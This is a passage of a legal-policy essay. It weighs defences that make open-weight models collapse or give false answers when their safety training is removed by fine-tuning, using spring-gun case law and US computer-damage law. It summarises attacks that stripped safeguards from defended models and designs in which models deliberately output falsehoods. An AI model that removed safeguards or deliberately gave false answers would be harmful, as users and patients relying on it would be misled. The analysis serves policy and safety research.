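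The tests leave out much of that material. The medical questions were multiple-choice exam questions, which differ greatly from discharge notes or dosing tables. None of the tests covered toxicology or hands-on computer security, where lawful training data looks most like harmful data, and all of them were in English. The mixed-data test used only one learning rate, at which even purely harmful data had lowered the model's score by about eight points. It did not cover the higher rates, at which purely harmful data destroyed the model.

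There were also only nine harmless set-ups: the seven tasks, the sensitive prompts and a run on clean general data. Even if the nine were a random sample of what people do with models, nine successes would be compatible with a false-trigger rate as high as 28 per cent. The clean general data came from Alpaca, which Wang and colleagues had also used to build the defence.

The harmless-training tests also used only Llama 2 7B, and SEAM affects other models differently. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the newer Llama 3 8B, general ability fell from 61.5 to 55.2, a loss of just over 10 per cent, before anyone had modified the model. By a threshold like TamperBench's, the defence had already damaged that model for every user. Harmful training then lowered Llama 3 8B's score to 35.5, at the same rate that had lowered Llama 2's to 42.7. The model that reacts most strongly at that rate therefore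 has no harmless-training results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested SEAM on very large models.

Chen and colleagues' results for SDD, another collapse design, are also encouraging. They measured small gains after harmless fine-tuning, but used only one dataset of chatbot conversations and two closely related models.

### Independent evidence

Nobody outside the teams that built these defences appears to have published a false-trigger rate for SEAM, SDD or Fool's Gold. TamperBench could produce one for SDD, because it includes both a re-implementation of SDD and harmless fine-tuning. But its main comparison excludes any run that wrecked the model, and an injured fine-tuner would want those runs counted. For each model and type of modification, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and reported the one that produced the most harmful model without reducing its ability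 by more than 10 per cent.

The closest independent evidence on neighbouring fields comes from Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection. They tried to remove an 8-billion-parameter model's ability to program in Perl without harming its ability in Python or Bash. In three of five runs, the damage to Bash exceeded their limit before they had removed enough Perl. When they added Bash to the material the procedure was supposed to protect, the damage to Bash still came first in all five new runs. In a separate experiment on geography facts, all 24 set-ups they tried did more collateral damage than they had allowed.

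Proud and Fram were deleting a skill, not making a model fail when modified, so their results apply to protective degradation only by analogy. Still, toxicology is about as close to poisoning as Bash is to Perl, so a provider who says that a mechanism affects only the dangerous part of a field should have to show it with tests in that field.

### The errors that Fool's Gold adds

An altered quantity or missing step in a false answer may make a procedure fail harmlessly, or may make it more dangerous than the original, including to neighbours. Russinovich found that 8.8 per cent of 1,408 false answers written for training might have increased the hazard, ranging from 5.8 to 11.9 per cent depending on the model. In an audit of 448 answers that models gave, the figure was 6.9 per cent for defended models and 1.3 per cent for mistaken answers from undefended models.

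The defence therefore raised the rate about fivefold, but this comparison leaves out correct answers given without the defence, which are dangerous in the way a malicious user wants. The percentages also come from judging the text of the answers, because nobody carried out the procedures. For most of the models, Russinovich did this screening after training, so it measured the risky answers but did not keep them out. The study does not show that anyone can yet produce false answers that reliably fail without causing harm.

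Russinovich also tested for errors in harmless work by asking 1,200 questions about ordinary biological laboratory procedures. On average across seven models, the share of correct answers fell by about 1 percentage point in the models as released and by about 3 points after safety removal. Two of the Qwen models showed no change, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much worse. As released, it gave a specific wrong value about 5 points more often than the original. After safety removal, it gave the correct value 10 points less often, and a specific wrong one 6 points more often, than an undefended model treated the same way.

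The first of those figures concerns people who download the model and never change it, for whom the mechanism was supposed to stay inactive. Russinovich acknowledges that the corruption in this model is not fully limited to hazardous requests. Casper and colleagues had listed such "ripple effects" among the known problems with planting false beliefs in a model. Of the seven models that met Russinovich's targets, gpt-oss-20b is also where the defence added the fewest flaws to hazardous answers. A provider would have a hard time justifying the defence in that model, where it has the least benefit and the most spillover.

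### How a low error rate can catch more innocent people than guilty ones

Most people who fine-tune a model have a legitimate purpose, so even a defence with a low error rate can harm many of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people carry out 10,000 fine-tuning runs on a defended model, and 1 per cent of the runs aim to remove its safety training. The defence stops 90 per cent of those runs and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore stops 90 harmful runs and 99 legitimate ones, so more than half of the runs it stops belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

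If $p$ is the share of runs aimed at safety removal, $d$ the share of those that the defence catches, and $f$ the false-trigger rate, the innocent share of all failures is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+dp}$$

The next table changes one of the invented rates at a time.

| Change to the example | Guilty runs that fail | Innocent runs that fail | Innocent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 99 | 52% |
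| False-trigger rate of 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| False-trigger rate of 5% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| Defence catches only 30% | 30 | 99 | 77% |
| Only 0.1% of runs aim at safety removal | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 10% of runs aim at safety removal | 900 | 90 | 9% |

With the original values of $p$ and $d$, the innocent outnumber the guilty among those harmed once the false-trigger rate passes 0.91 per cent. Nine clean set-ups are far too few to rule out a rate that high. The built-in shut-off that Katz and colleagues made stopped every fine-tuning run they tried, so in the example it would stop all 9,900 innocent runs.

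A catch rate of 90 per cent is probably too high. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, five of which had added defences, and found at least one modification to each that made it highly harmful while leaving most of its ability intact. Wang and colleagues report that one kind of weight edit succeeded against SEAM 98 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the undefended model. Attackers can switch to whatever method works and share it, so the catch rate is likely to fall over time while the false-trigger rate stays the same.

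The hardest figure to find is $p$, because the provider of an open model cannot see who fine-tunes it or why. The label "guilty" is also rough, because this calculation counts safety testers, who remove safeguards on purpose, among the 90.

### The people behind each derivative

A count of failed runs doesn't measure how much harm each failure causes. If a model collapses into nonsense, the fine-tuner will normally notice and not pass it on, so the loss is the cost of the run and the time spent looking for the cause. A model that only partly collapses, or that gives false answers, is more likely to be passed on and could lead to a patient being poisoned.

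*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows how widely derivatives can spread. It found 12,360 repositories connected with safety removal on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Of these, 3,471 held an original modified model, 8,164 held compressed copies and 547 held merges with other models. That is about two and a half repositories of copies or merges for each original. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 1,643 applications included such a model, recommended one or used one by default. An AI model sorted the results, and the figures count repositories, many of which may hold the same weights.

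Some people at the end of these chains have no harmful purpose. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the undefended Llama 2 refused 24 per cent of safe prompts, which gives ordinary users good reason to look for a version that refuses less. Others may install an application without knowing which model it uses. Russinovich warns that innocent users of modified derivatives could receive confident falsehoods.

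The 90 runs the defence catches correctly can also hurt innocent people. In the invented example, suppose the design makes modified models give false answers. Of the 99 innocent derivatives, 10 reach the public, because most of the firms find the problem first. Of the 90 derivatives made by people who wanted the safeguards gone, 45 reach the public. Each public derivative has 200 users, and 30 per cent of the users of those 45 have no harmful purpose. The false triggers then expose 2,000 innocent users to false answers, and the correct triggers expose 2,700. If the 45 also have an average of two and a half copies each, with as many users per copy as the original, the second number rises to 9,450. A perfect trigger would protect only the 2,000 users exposed by false triggers.

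Fool's Gold directs its false answers at hazardous requests, so an innocent user exposed to the defence is normally injured only if they ask something close to such a request, receive a false answer and act on it without checking. The laboratory questions give a rough idea of the spillover. If each of the 9,450 users asked one such question, and the model behaved like gpt-oss-20b, the defence would add nearly 600 specific wrong values. If it behaved like Qwen3.5-27B, the defence would add none that Russinovich's test could detect.

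These questions were about laboratory work, and nobody has published the same test for clinical dosing. The nurse in the Welsh hospital example would be at risk if a question about a patient's dose is similar enough to the hazardous requests used in training to trigger a false answer.

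## Test the design against the law of mechanical traps

Since the early nineteenth century, judges have heard cases about devices that hurt the wrong person. A spring gun is a loaded gun with a wire running from its trigger to a door or across a path, so anyone who moves the wire fires it. Landowners set spring guns against poachers and thieves, and some of the wounded sued. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, asks what these cases mean for security robots. The cases fit model weights less well, because a model normally hurts people only when somebody relies on its output.

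The trap cases set the limits of a defence. An injured person must first prove a tort, which for a gunshot is usually battery, an intentional and harmful contact. The owner then claims a privilege to protect property, and the court decides how far that privilege goes. A provider that has committed no tort needs no privilege, so these cases matter only if a fine-tuner or a patient has a claim against the provider.

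### From notice to prohibition

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man went into an English wood to gather nuts. The owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns there. The man knew about them, but he accidentally trod on a wire and a gun wounded him. The Court of King's Bench rejected his claim because he had notice of the guns. The judges accepted that the owner could not lawfully have shot him in person. The Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840) recounts that Mr Justice Best thought severe measures became necessary when an owner was away. Mr Justice Holroyd reasoned that a trespasser who knew about the guns had fired the gun himself.

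*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) reached the opposite result. The defendant grew expensive tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun with wires across the paths and gave no warning. The gun injured the plaintiff, who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl, and he won his case. According to *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926), Best, by then Chief Justice, treated the lack of notice as a sign that the owner had set the gun to injure people, not to deter them. Mr Justice Burrough gave the broader reason that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

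Notice is not the whole test, so a clear warning in a model's documentation may not be enough to protect a provider from liability. Parliament overrode *Ilott* in 1827 after a public outcry, and Parliament's rule survives in section 31 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861. The section makes it a crime to set a spring gun, man trap or other engine "calculated to destroy human life or inflict grievous bodily harm" on a trespasser or anyone else who comes into contact with it. The exceptions are ordinary vermin traps and devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. There is no exception for an owner who puts up a warning, and the crime is complete before anyone gets hurt.

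The section would probably not cover weights. In *Wootton v Dawkins* (1857), a man touched a wire and set off a loud explosion that threw him down and slightly injured his face. He lost under the 1827 Act because he had no evidence that the device was likely to kill or cause grievous harm. The section fits a collapsed model much less well than it fits that device, and a criminal court would have to strain the word "engine" to include a file that leads a nurse to give the wrong dose.

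American courts never accepted *Ilott* in full. The best-known American case began in an Iowa farmhouse that had stood empty for about ten years. Edward and Bertha Briney had suffered repeated break-ins there, and had boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning of the gun. A month later Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and lost much of the flesh and some of the bone of his lower leg. He pleaded guilty to a minor theft and paid a $50 fine. When he sued, a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

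In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the judgment against the Brineys. An owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure, even against someone who is breaking the law. The court declined to decide whether punitive damages were allowable, because the Brineys had not raised that objection at trial. *Katko* therefore offers little support to a fine-tuner seeking punitive damages from a provider, although the opinion mentions Ohio and Colorado cases that allowed them.

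Justice Larson dissented. Both Brineys had said they only meant to frighten intruders, and Larson thought the jury should have decided whether that was true. He would have held an owner liable for intending serious injury or for setting a device carelessly, but not automatically for every injury. He would also have denied punitive damages to anyone hurt while committing a serious crime. The argument about intention would not help some providers much, because a training objective is good evidence of what they wanted. SEAM's objective, for example, includes a term specifically so that harmful training damages the model's general ability.

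Don Ceballos wired a loaded pistol to his garage doors after a theft and an attempted break-in. Two days later, while he was out, an unarmed 16-year-old forced the lock, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the conviction in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Ceballos argued that he could have shot a burglar if he had been at home. The court refused to recognise that excuse in criminal law, because guilt would then depend on who happened to open the door. It added that the excuse would have failed anyway, because only the boy and his companion were on the premises and the burglary threatened no one's life.

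### The modern American rules

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the law of torts in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The *Restatement* is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Section 84 covers milder devices, meaning those neither intended nor likely to cause death or serious bodily harm. An owner is not liable for the bodily harm such a device does to a deliberate intruder if all of these conditions hold:

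- The owner reasonably needs a device of this kind to protect the property.
- The particular device is reasonable in the circumstances.
- People customarily use such devices for this purpose, or the owner takes reasonable care to let likely intruders know about it.

Section 85 covers devices that are intended or likely to kill or seriously injure. The owner escapes liability only if the intrusion was in fact one that the owner could lawfully have met with the same force if present. An honest and reasonable mistake is not enough. The court in *Ceballos* quotes the official comment that the intruder must really have been a danger to life or have come to commit certain serious crimes. States disagree about which crimes count. Bohlen and Burns found that most decided cases protected an owner whose gun had hit an actual burglar, even in an empty building, though they preferred to restrict the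 privilege to occupied homes.

The same institute's *Model Penal Code*, a draft criminal code that many states have drawn on, is stricter. Under Section 3.06(5), using a device to protect property is never justified if the device is designed to cause death or serious injury, or if the owner knows it creates a substantial risk of either. Using any other device is justified only if it is reasonable under the circumstances as the owner believes them to be, and if the device is customarily used for that purpose or the owner takes reasonable care to warn likely intruders.

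In *State v. Moore* (1863), a Connecticut court held that setting a spring gun on one's own premises was not unlawful in itself. The owner might still have to pay for injuries, and might face prosecution for nuisance if the gun endangered the public. By analogy, an American provider would not break the law of traps just by publishing self-disabling weights.

### Why the law restricts traps

Mr Justice Burrough's principle that an owner may not do by device what he could not do in person doesn't explain all the cases, and Bohlen and Burns doubted that it was a general rule of the common law. A landowner may put up barbed wire, even though it sometimes scratches a harmless trespasser whom he would have no right to scratch by hand. The law allows this small excess because an owner can't patrol a whole boundary, but it doesn't allow a gun because the excess is too great.

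The other argument is that a fence or a spring gun cannot distinguish a lawful visitor from an intruder. Bohlen and Burns add that it can't adjust its force to the particular intrusion or give the warning that a person on the spot would normally have to give. In *Pierce v. Commonwealth* (1923), a Virginia shopkeeper's spring gun killed a policeman who tried the unlocked shop door. The North Herts Museum's *Man Traps and Spring Guns at Burymead* also mentions English landowners and staff who fell victim to their own traps.

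This argument also explains why the law can excuse a person for a mistaken shooting but not for setting a trap that makes the same mistake possible. A South Carolina court held in *State v. Green* (1921) that an owner who sets a spring gun is liable to a harmless intruder, even one who looked so suspicious that the owner, if present, could have been excused for shooting. A person must actually believe there is danger before using deadly force, and Bohlen and Burns explain that this leaves a chance that someone at the scene might notice in time that the intruder is harmless. The court in *Ceballos* made the same point when it called deadly devices "without mercy or discretion".

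### Posner on deterrence

While the Brineys' appeal was pending, Posner (1971) argued in *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* that neither a general permission for deadly traps nor a general ban was likely to keep the total cost down. He saw growing tulips and keeping peafowl, the activities in conflict in *Bird*, as both legitimate. A spring gun might be the cheapest way to guard tulips where there were hardly any police, but it also endangered people who went after their animals. Posner wanted courts to judge reasonableness by considering the value of the property, the chance of innocent trespass, the warning, the deadliness of the device and the cost of other protection. If a device that only wounds is enough, there is no reason to allow one that kills. Krier (1996), in *Capture and Counteraction*, similarly weighs what society gains and loses by allowing self-help in general.

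Deterrence depends on what the wrongdoer expects. In the simplest model, a person goes ahead if

$$G > pS$$

where $G$ is what they hope to gain, $p$ is the chance they think they have of setting off the trap, and $S$ is what they would lose if they did. If they have never heard of the trap, $p$ is zero and it deters nobody, however much damage it does. Bohlen and Burns made this point about unusual barriers without notice. Publicity raises $p$, but it may also help a skilled attacker avoid the mechanism.

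Applied to weights, the formula suggests that collapse is a weak deterrent. The attacker loses one training run and can start again from the original file, so $S$ is small. Falsification could waste weeks of an attacker's laboratory work, and suspicion of it alone might deter some people. But honest users of modified models would have the same reason for suspicion, so falsification deters more partly by making everyone trust modified models less.

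### Collapse and the loss of work

A model that outputs nonsense causes no physical injury, so section 85 and the English statute have little bearing on it. Even section 84 is about bodily harm. The closest trap case is *Johnson*, in which only fowls were harmed. The defendant had warned his neighbour before scattering poison on his own land, and it killed the neighbour's birds when they strayed there. The Supreme Court of Connecticut considered the warning sufficient but still held him liable, because he had no right to destroy the birds for a simple trespass.

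*Johnson* also answers Mr Justice Holroyd well. A provider could adapt his argument to say that the fine-tuner wrecked the model by running the training. The Connecticut judges imagined a landowner who announces that he will stand in his field with a gun and shoot anyone who enters, then does so. Nobody would say the trespasser had fired the gun. An owner who sets a spring gun likewise arranges the means and intends the result, while the trespasser hopes to avoid it. On that reasoning, the collapse is mainly the provider's act, even though the fine-tuner started it.

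SEAM differs from the poison in *Johnson* in important ways. The neighbour there already owned the fowls when they were poisoned. SEAM ruins the modified copy and the work that went into it, but leaves the fine-tuner's data and the original download intact. A court might treat this as the failure of something the provider supplied, not as the destruction of the fine-tuner's property. The comparison with *Johnson* would be much stronger if a mechanism deleted the fine-tuner's own files. English law was uncertain even about living animals. In *Deane v Clayton* (1817), a landowner's hidden spear killed a dog that was chasing a hare, and the judges split equally over whether the dog's owner could recover.

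The Connecticut judges in *Johnson* also thought that a lawsuit would probably have kept the birds away, so poison was unnecessary. A provider often can't sue, because it doesn't know who downloaded the model. The judges thought that if people needed more protection against winged animals whose owners were hard to identify, the legislature should provide it.

Bohlen and Burns found that courts allowed a properly strung barbed-wire fence but held owners liable for wire so loose that it entangled cattle. A rail along the top reduced the danger because animals could see it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more like building an ordinary wall, and making all training expensive is at worst like building a tall one. If a model collapses completely, the fine-tuner can at least see that it has failed. A SEAM model that has lost a sixth of its general ability but still writes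 fluently is closer to loose wire that is hard to see. A provider who could have made the failure obvious would find it hard to defend a design that allows this kind of partial damage.

### Falsification and physical injury

False answers can injure people, which brings falsification closer to the spring gun. In *Katko*, the Supreme Court of Iowa notes the United States Supreme Court's explanation in *United Zinc & Chemical Co. v. Britt* (1922) that a person who sets a mantrap has "expected the trespasser and prepared an injury". A provider that uses falsification has expected someone to remove the model's safeguards and has prepared false answers in response. Whether that counts as preparing an injury depends on the subject of the answer. A wrong detail in a weapons procedure may only make the procedure fail, but a wrong dose can kill the person who takes it.

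Section 85 applies if serious harm is intended or likely. The provider can reasonably argue that it intended a failed experiment and that most of its false answers will produce one. That argument is weaker under the *Model Penal Code*, where the test is whether the provider knows of a substantial risk. The provider would know of a risk if an audit found some decoys more dangerous than the correct answer, as Russinovich's did for about 7 per cent of them. Nobody has decided whether that rate is "substantial", but a court would probably consider how severe the injuries could be as well as how likely they are.

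The injury is also less direct. Katko was shot when he opened a door. In the Welsh hospital example, a firm had to build a product, a hospital had to buy it, and a nurse had to trust an answer that someone might have checked. It would be hard to call this a battery on the patient, whom the provider never had in mind. Negligence or deceit fits better. The trap cases would then have a narrower use, which is to weaken the provider's argument that it was only protecting its model.

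If a false instruction injures someone who really is building a weapon, section 85 may protect the provider, because the danger to life was real. The same instruction could leave the provider liable to a neighbour. In a California criminal case, the provider could not rely on this exception.

### The fine-tuner with permission

Spring guns usually stood on the owner's land and injured people who had no right to be there. A person who downloads open weights runs them on their own computer, often under a licence that allows modification. The provider has handed over that copy and no longer has possession of it to defend. Section 84 protects an owner only against a deliberate intruder, and a legitimate fine-tuner is not one.

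The old law was strict about injuries to people who had permission to be on the land. *Johnson* mentions a landowner who sets a spring gun where a neighbour has a right of way. Even the defenders of *Ilott* admitted that this landowner would be liable, although the neighbour knew about the gun. A warning in the documentation might therefore not be enough to avoid liability if the licence permits people to fine-tune the model and the mechanism makes fine-tuning dangerous. Modern disclosure duties are a separate matter.

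Bohlen and Burns considered a milder case, in which an owner blocks the prepared entrance to a property with a dangerous barrier. They found no decision on it, but thought the owner should be liable unless the visitor actually knew of the danger. Fine-tuning an open model is like using the prepared entrance, and the built-in shut-off that Katz and colleagues tested blocks it completely. The shut-off does much less harm than a gunshot, but under this reasoning a provider that published such a model while inviting people to fine-tune it would have a weak defense.

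A person who goes beyond the licence loses some of this protection. Bohlen and Burns treat a guest who climbs a wall instead of using the path as a trespasser, and a fine-tuner who deliberately removes safeguards in breach of the licence is in a similar position. Trespassers still have rights, as Katko did while stealing jars. A safety tester is harder to classify, because the tester checks whether the safeguards hold, much as the policeman in *Pierce* tried a door to find out whether it was secure, but may not have this particular provider's permission.

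### A trigger that reacts to some changes and not others

A provider can fairly object that its mechanism is more selective than a tripwire. SEAM, for example, barely affected the harmless fine-tuning in its tests. Someone might compare such a design to a guard dog.

Bohlen and Burns observed that even a guard dog recognises only the most frequent lawful visitors. The SEAM evidence has the same limit, because it covers common kinds of fine-tuning but not the unusual lawful work that looks most like an attacker's.

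A trigger in the weights can respond to the direction of a change or to the loss of refusals, but not to the reason someone made the change. A poison-control service and a poisoner might train the model on similar text. The damage also doesn't match the danger. In the SEAM tests, it depended on the learning rate and the number of training steps, so a careful hospital contractor who trains for a long time could end up with a more damaged model than a criminal who trains briefly.

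A provider that publishes a model can at least say that it cannot supervise each use. But CTRAP is meant for services that fine-tune models for their customers. The provider of such a service is like a property owner who is home when a visitor arrives, because it can inspect the data, ask a question or refuse the job. The usual excuse for setting a trap, that the owner cannot always be present, is therefore much weaker.

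### Defence of others

A provider's best reply is that it is protecting lives. The cases that condemn traps mostly involve traps set to protect property, such as jars, tools and tulips, and Getzler (2006), in *Use of Force in Protecting Property*, argues that only a threat to a person can justify serious violence. If a model stripped of its safeguards could help someone release a pathogen, the provider could point to such a threat. The trial judge in *Katko* told the jury that a spring gun could be justified against a trespasser who was endangering human life. A person may also generally use reasonable force to protect a stranger from an unlawful attack, and disabling a model is a small harm compared with the massacre it would prevent.

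A man who fires carefully at a murderous attacker and hits a passer-by who appears without warning is normally not liable, because he had good reason to shoot and no reason to expect the passer-by. Bohlen and Burns suggested that the same might apply when a spring gun protecting the occupants of a home at night hits an innocent person. A provider could argue that a legitimate fine-tuner is like the passer-by.

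The reply is weak on imminence, the requirement that the danger be about to happen. Someone who strips a model's safeguards must still want a weapon, get useful instructions, obtain materials and make the weapon work. Many people who remove safeguards want only fewer refusals. Ceballos also feared a future danger, that he would come home to find a desperate thief inside, but that fear did not justify a trap that went off while the house was empty.

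The provider can reasonably answer that imminence matters largely because a person who can wait should wait, and a provider of open weights can't wait because publication is its last chance to act. A court might therefore accept a somewhat more distant danger. But the provider also chose to publish, and a court would be less sympathetic to someone who had created the emergency.

Whether a trap is necessary depends on the alternatives. The provider could keep the weights on its own servers or, for a new model, leave the dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. If the provider does use a trap, it has little reason to choose hidden false answers when an obvious shut-off would achieve its aim.

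The mechanism also has to protect somebody. An attacker may get past it, as Hossain and colleagues did with every defended model they tested, or use a similarly capable open model that has no trap. In either case, the mechanism might delay an unskilled attacker, which has some value, but the provider could not honestly call it the public's only protection against a pathogen.

Error is the hardest part of the test for a provider to pass. A person defending others may make a reasonable mistake about who is dangerous. Under section 85 and *State v. Green*, a person who leaves the decision to a deadly device takes the risk of that mistake. The passer-by argument would avoid this rule, but Bohlen and Burns admitted that no decision supported it. It also depends on innocent intrusion being extremely unlikely. They had in mind an occupied house at night, where almost nobody but a burglar would try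 to get in. A provider that publishes open weights expects strangers to modify them, mostly for legitimate purposes, so it cannot call innocent modification unforeseeable.

The reply is therefore much stronger for collapse than for falsification. If a false trigger loses a firm a few days' work, the law may well accept that loss for a real reduction in the risk of mass death. The *Restatement* allows a person to damage someone else's property in an emergency to save lives, though they generally have to pay for the damage. By analogy, a provider who could prove that collapse protects the public might keep the mechanism and compensate the fine-tuners it harms by mistake. Compensation is a much poorer remedy when falsification has killed a patient through a wrong dose, and it is awkward to defend a mechanism that produces false medical answers on the ground that it saves other people's lives.

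## Test it against the law on disabling code and self-help by software sellers

Software sellers have been switching off their customers' programs since at least the 1980s, usually over an unpaid bill. Those disputes are a closer match for weights built to fail when modified than the spring-gun cases are, because the injury is normally a program that stops working. Computer-crime statutes punish people who damage other people's computers or data, and the civil law of self-help governs when a seller may disable a product.

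### The American offence

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (a)(5)(A) applies to a person who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Unlike most of the Act's offences, it does not require someone to enter a computer without permission. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), sets out the elements, each of which the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. Victims can also sue.

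The fine-tuner's choice to download the file might not protect a provider that claims it transmitted nothing, because courts have rejected similar arguments. North Texas Preventive Imaging, a Dallas firm that made diagnostic scans, bought a system for enhancing medical images and later tried to cancel the purchase. The seller replied that the software would stop working on 31 January 1996 unless the firm signed a new licence. The seller had sent a routine update disk containing a hidden time bomb, which is code that disables a program on a set date, and the firm had loaded the disk itself. In *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996), a federal court in California held that sending such a disk could count as transmission if the sender intended harm. According to *The Danger With Time Bombs* (Grosdidier, 2011), the court also barred the seller from withholding the disks that reset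 the clock.

Other judges have read "transmission" just as broadly. In *Gomar v. Novelli* (1998), the seller of a laminating machine had allegedly loaded a time bomb before delivery, and a New Jersey court treated shipping the machine as transmission. In *Citrin*, a case about an employee who erased data, an appeals court thought it irrelevant whether the erasing program had come from a disk or the internet (Federal Bar Association, 2011). Publishing weights for download would almost certainly count as transmission too.

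*Shaw v. Toshiba America Information Systems, Inc.* (1999) could extend the offence to derivatives. Laptop buyers complained that a faulty chip silently corrupted data on floppy disks. One defendant was a subsidiary of the chip's original designer and had never supplied Toshiba. The designer had accused Toshiba of copying the chip, then settled for royalties. A Texas judge still kept the subsidiary in the case because it could have foreseen that the faulty code would spread through someone else's products. The argument transfers easily to AI providers, who can foresee that people will pass on modified models. But *Shaw* is weak authority because the judge only refused to end the case early, and a Minnesota judge ruled for the seller on a similar claim in *Christian v. Sony Corp. of America* (2001). The statute now also bars civil suits over negligently designed software.

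### Intending the damage

The provider must intend the damage as well as intend to send the code. Kalow & Springnut, a law firm, used office software that stopped working in March 2006 and cost more than $15,000 to upgrade. *CFAA requires intent to cause harm, not merely intent to transmit*, a post on the lawyer's blog Internet Cases, explains that a New Jersey court dismissed the firm's first complaint because it alleged that the seller intentionally sent code that did damage, but not that the seller intended the damage. The court let the firm try again, and Grosdidier reports that its claim survived once it alleged that the seller had meant the time bomb to force an upgrade.

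Someone who strips a model's safeguards and ends up with nonsense could easily prove the provider's intent. SEAM's training objective includes a term meant to produce that outcome. A legitimate fine-tuner would have more difficulty, because the provider didn't intend to damage that person's model, so a false trigger looks reckless at worst. Subsection (a)(5)(B) of the Act covers reckless damage only when the offender accessed the computer without authorization, and a provider who publishes a file never enters the fine-tuner's computer. Oddly, the Act may therefore protect the person who removes safeguards better than the firm with the Welsh discharge notes.

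A prosecutor could try to close this gap by arguing that someone who means to damage one computer but damages another has still intended damage. Criminal law often accepts this reasoning when a shot aimed at one person hits another, but no court appears to have applied it to this offence. It would be simpler to prosecute a provider who knew that the mechanism would affect everyone who modified the weights. The shut-off that Katz and colleagues built broke every fine-tuning run they tried, and a provider who published it after seeing those results could hardly claim that the next failure was accidental.

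### What counts as damage

Damage under the Act means impairing the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. A built-in shut-off easily meets this definition because it makes the program unavailable. Whether collapse counts as damage is more debatable. The fine-tuner had a working model before training and has a broken one afterwards, but the provider could argue that this damaged only a copy the fine-tuner was already changing. The prosecutor probably has the better argument, since the definition makes no exception for copies. In a case about printers, a California judge accepted that an update did damage if it lowered the printers' value by reducing what they could do.

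A false answer is new text, and what it impairs is not obvious until somebody stores it. If the hospital's software writes a wrong dose into a patient's record, that impairs the record's integrity. The buyers in *Shaw* made a similar complaint about a chip that stored corrupt data and reported success.

A fine-tuner who sues must usually show at least $5,000 of loss in a one-year period. Renting computing power for a small training run can cost much less, but time spent finding the fault and restoring the model also counts toward the loss. The minimum does not apply if the violation impaired, or could have impaired, someone's medical care. The fine-tuner has two years to sue.

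A "protected" computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. It can be outside the United States if its use affects American commerce or communication. Nearly any machine that can download a large model from an American site will probably qualify, including one in Cardiff.

### Whether a warning authorises the damage

Most of the decided cases depend on authorization. In *San Miguel v. HP Inc* (2018), buyers said that an update in September 2016 had made their printers reject other companies' ink. One printer displayed a message that its cartridges were damaged and that the colour ones were empty, when they were not. Judge Edward Davila dismissed the claims that depended on unauthorized access, because HP had permission to update the printers. He allowed the claim under subsection (a)(5)(A), which requires only that the damage be unauthorized, because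 the buyers had not agreed to the damage. HP later settled, and the Saveri Law Firm, which represented buyers, reports that the settlement forbids HP from reactivating the blocking feature.

The same judge dismissed a very similar claim in *Parziale v. HP, Inc* (2020). The online store page had warned that the printer was meant only for cartridges with an HP chip and that others might stop working in future. John Parziale said he had relied on that page when he bought the printer. He had therefore known that this could happen, and the judge held that the damage was not "without authorization". The judge also dismissed a claim for interference with property on the same ground.

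A third group of HP customers did better. Law Street Media's *Plaintiffs Largely Prevail in HP Printer Firmware Class Action Dismissal Opinion* reports that HP pointed to disclosures on its web pages, but the judge accepted for the time being that the buyers had not been on notice. TechSpot's *HP settles lawsuit over ink-blocking printer update* reports that the case later settled. HP admitted nothing and paid the other affected customers nothing, but owners of certain models can now refuse updates that block ink.

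The closest case to a model that fails when modified concerns the iPhone. In 2007 Apple announced that many unauthorized unlocking programs damaged the phone's software, and that its next update would probably make the modified phones permanently inoperable. It released the update four days later, and phones stopped working. Owners sued, alleging that the damage was neither accidental nor unavoidable, according to Fortune's *Apple hit with $1.2 billion class action for bricking iPhones* (2007). The update came with a warning in capital letters that a modified phone "may" become permanently inoperable. The judge in *In re Apple & AT&TM Antitrust Litigation* (2008) refused to dismiss the computer-damage claim because "may" made the warning too ambiguous.

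Internet Cases' *Case shows the surprising narrowness of a key hacking statute definition* describes how a New Jersey court applied that reasoning to Sony in 2019. Sony had sent an update that disabled the Dash, a small internet device. Sony's licence allowed updates that "may change or delete the nature of features". The judge thought a customer would expect such updates to improve the device, and would not read the clause as permission to destroy it.

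These rulings are hard to reconcile. HP's successful warning also used the word "may". But Parziale could read it before buying and choose another printer, while iPhone owners already had their phones. His printer also worked again as soon as he put in an HP cartridge. All the rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the customer's account is true, so the rulings show which claims can proceed, not which would win at trial.

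For weights, the safest warning would appear on the download page and describe both the change that triggers the mechanism and its effect. If a person reads that harmful training will ruin the modified copy and then trains the model on harmful material, they have a weak claim. They have a better one if harmless data ruins the model, because the warning did not cover that. Falsification needs an especially direct warning. Many models come with a notice that their answers may be wrong, but accepting that notice does not mean agreeing to deliberate falsehoods, just as accepting Sony's clause did not mean agreeing to a dead device.

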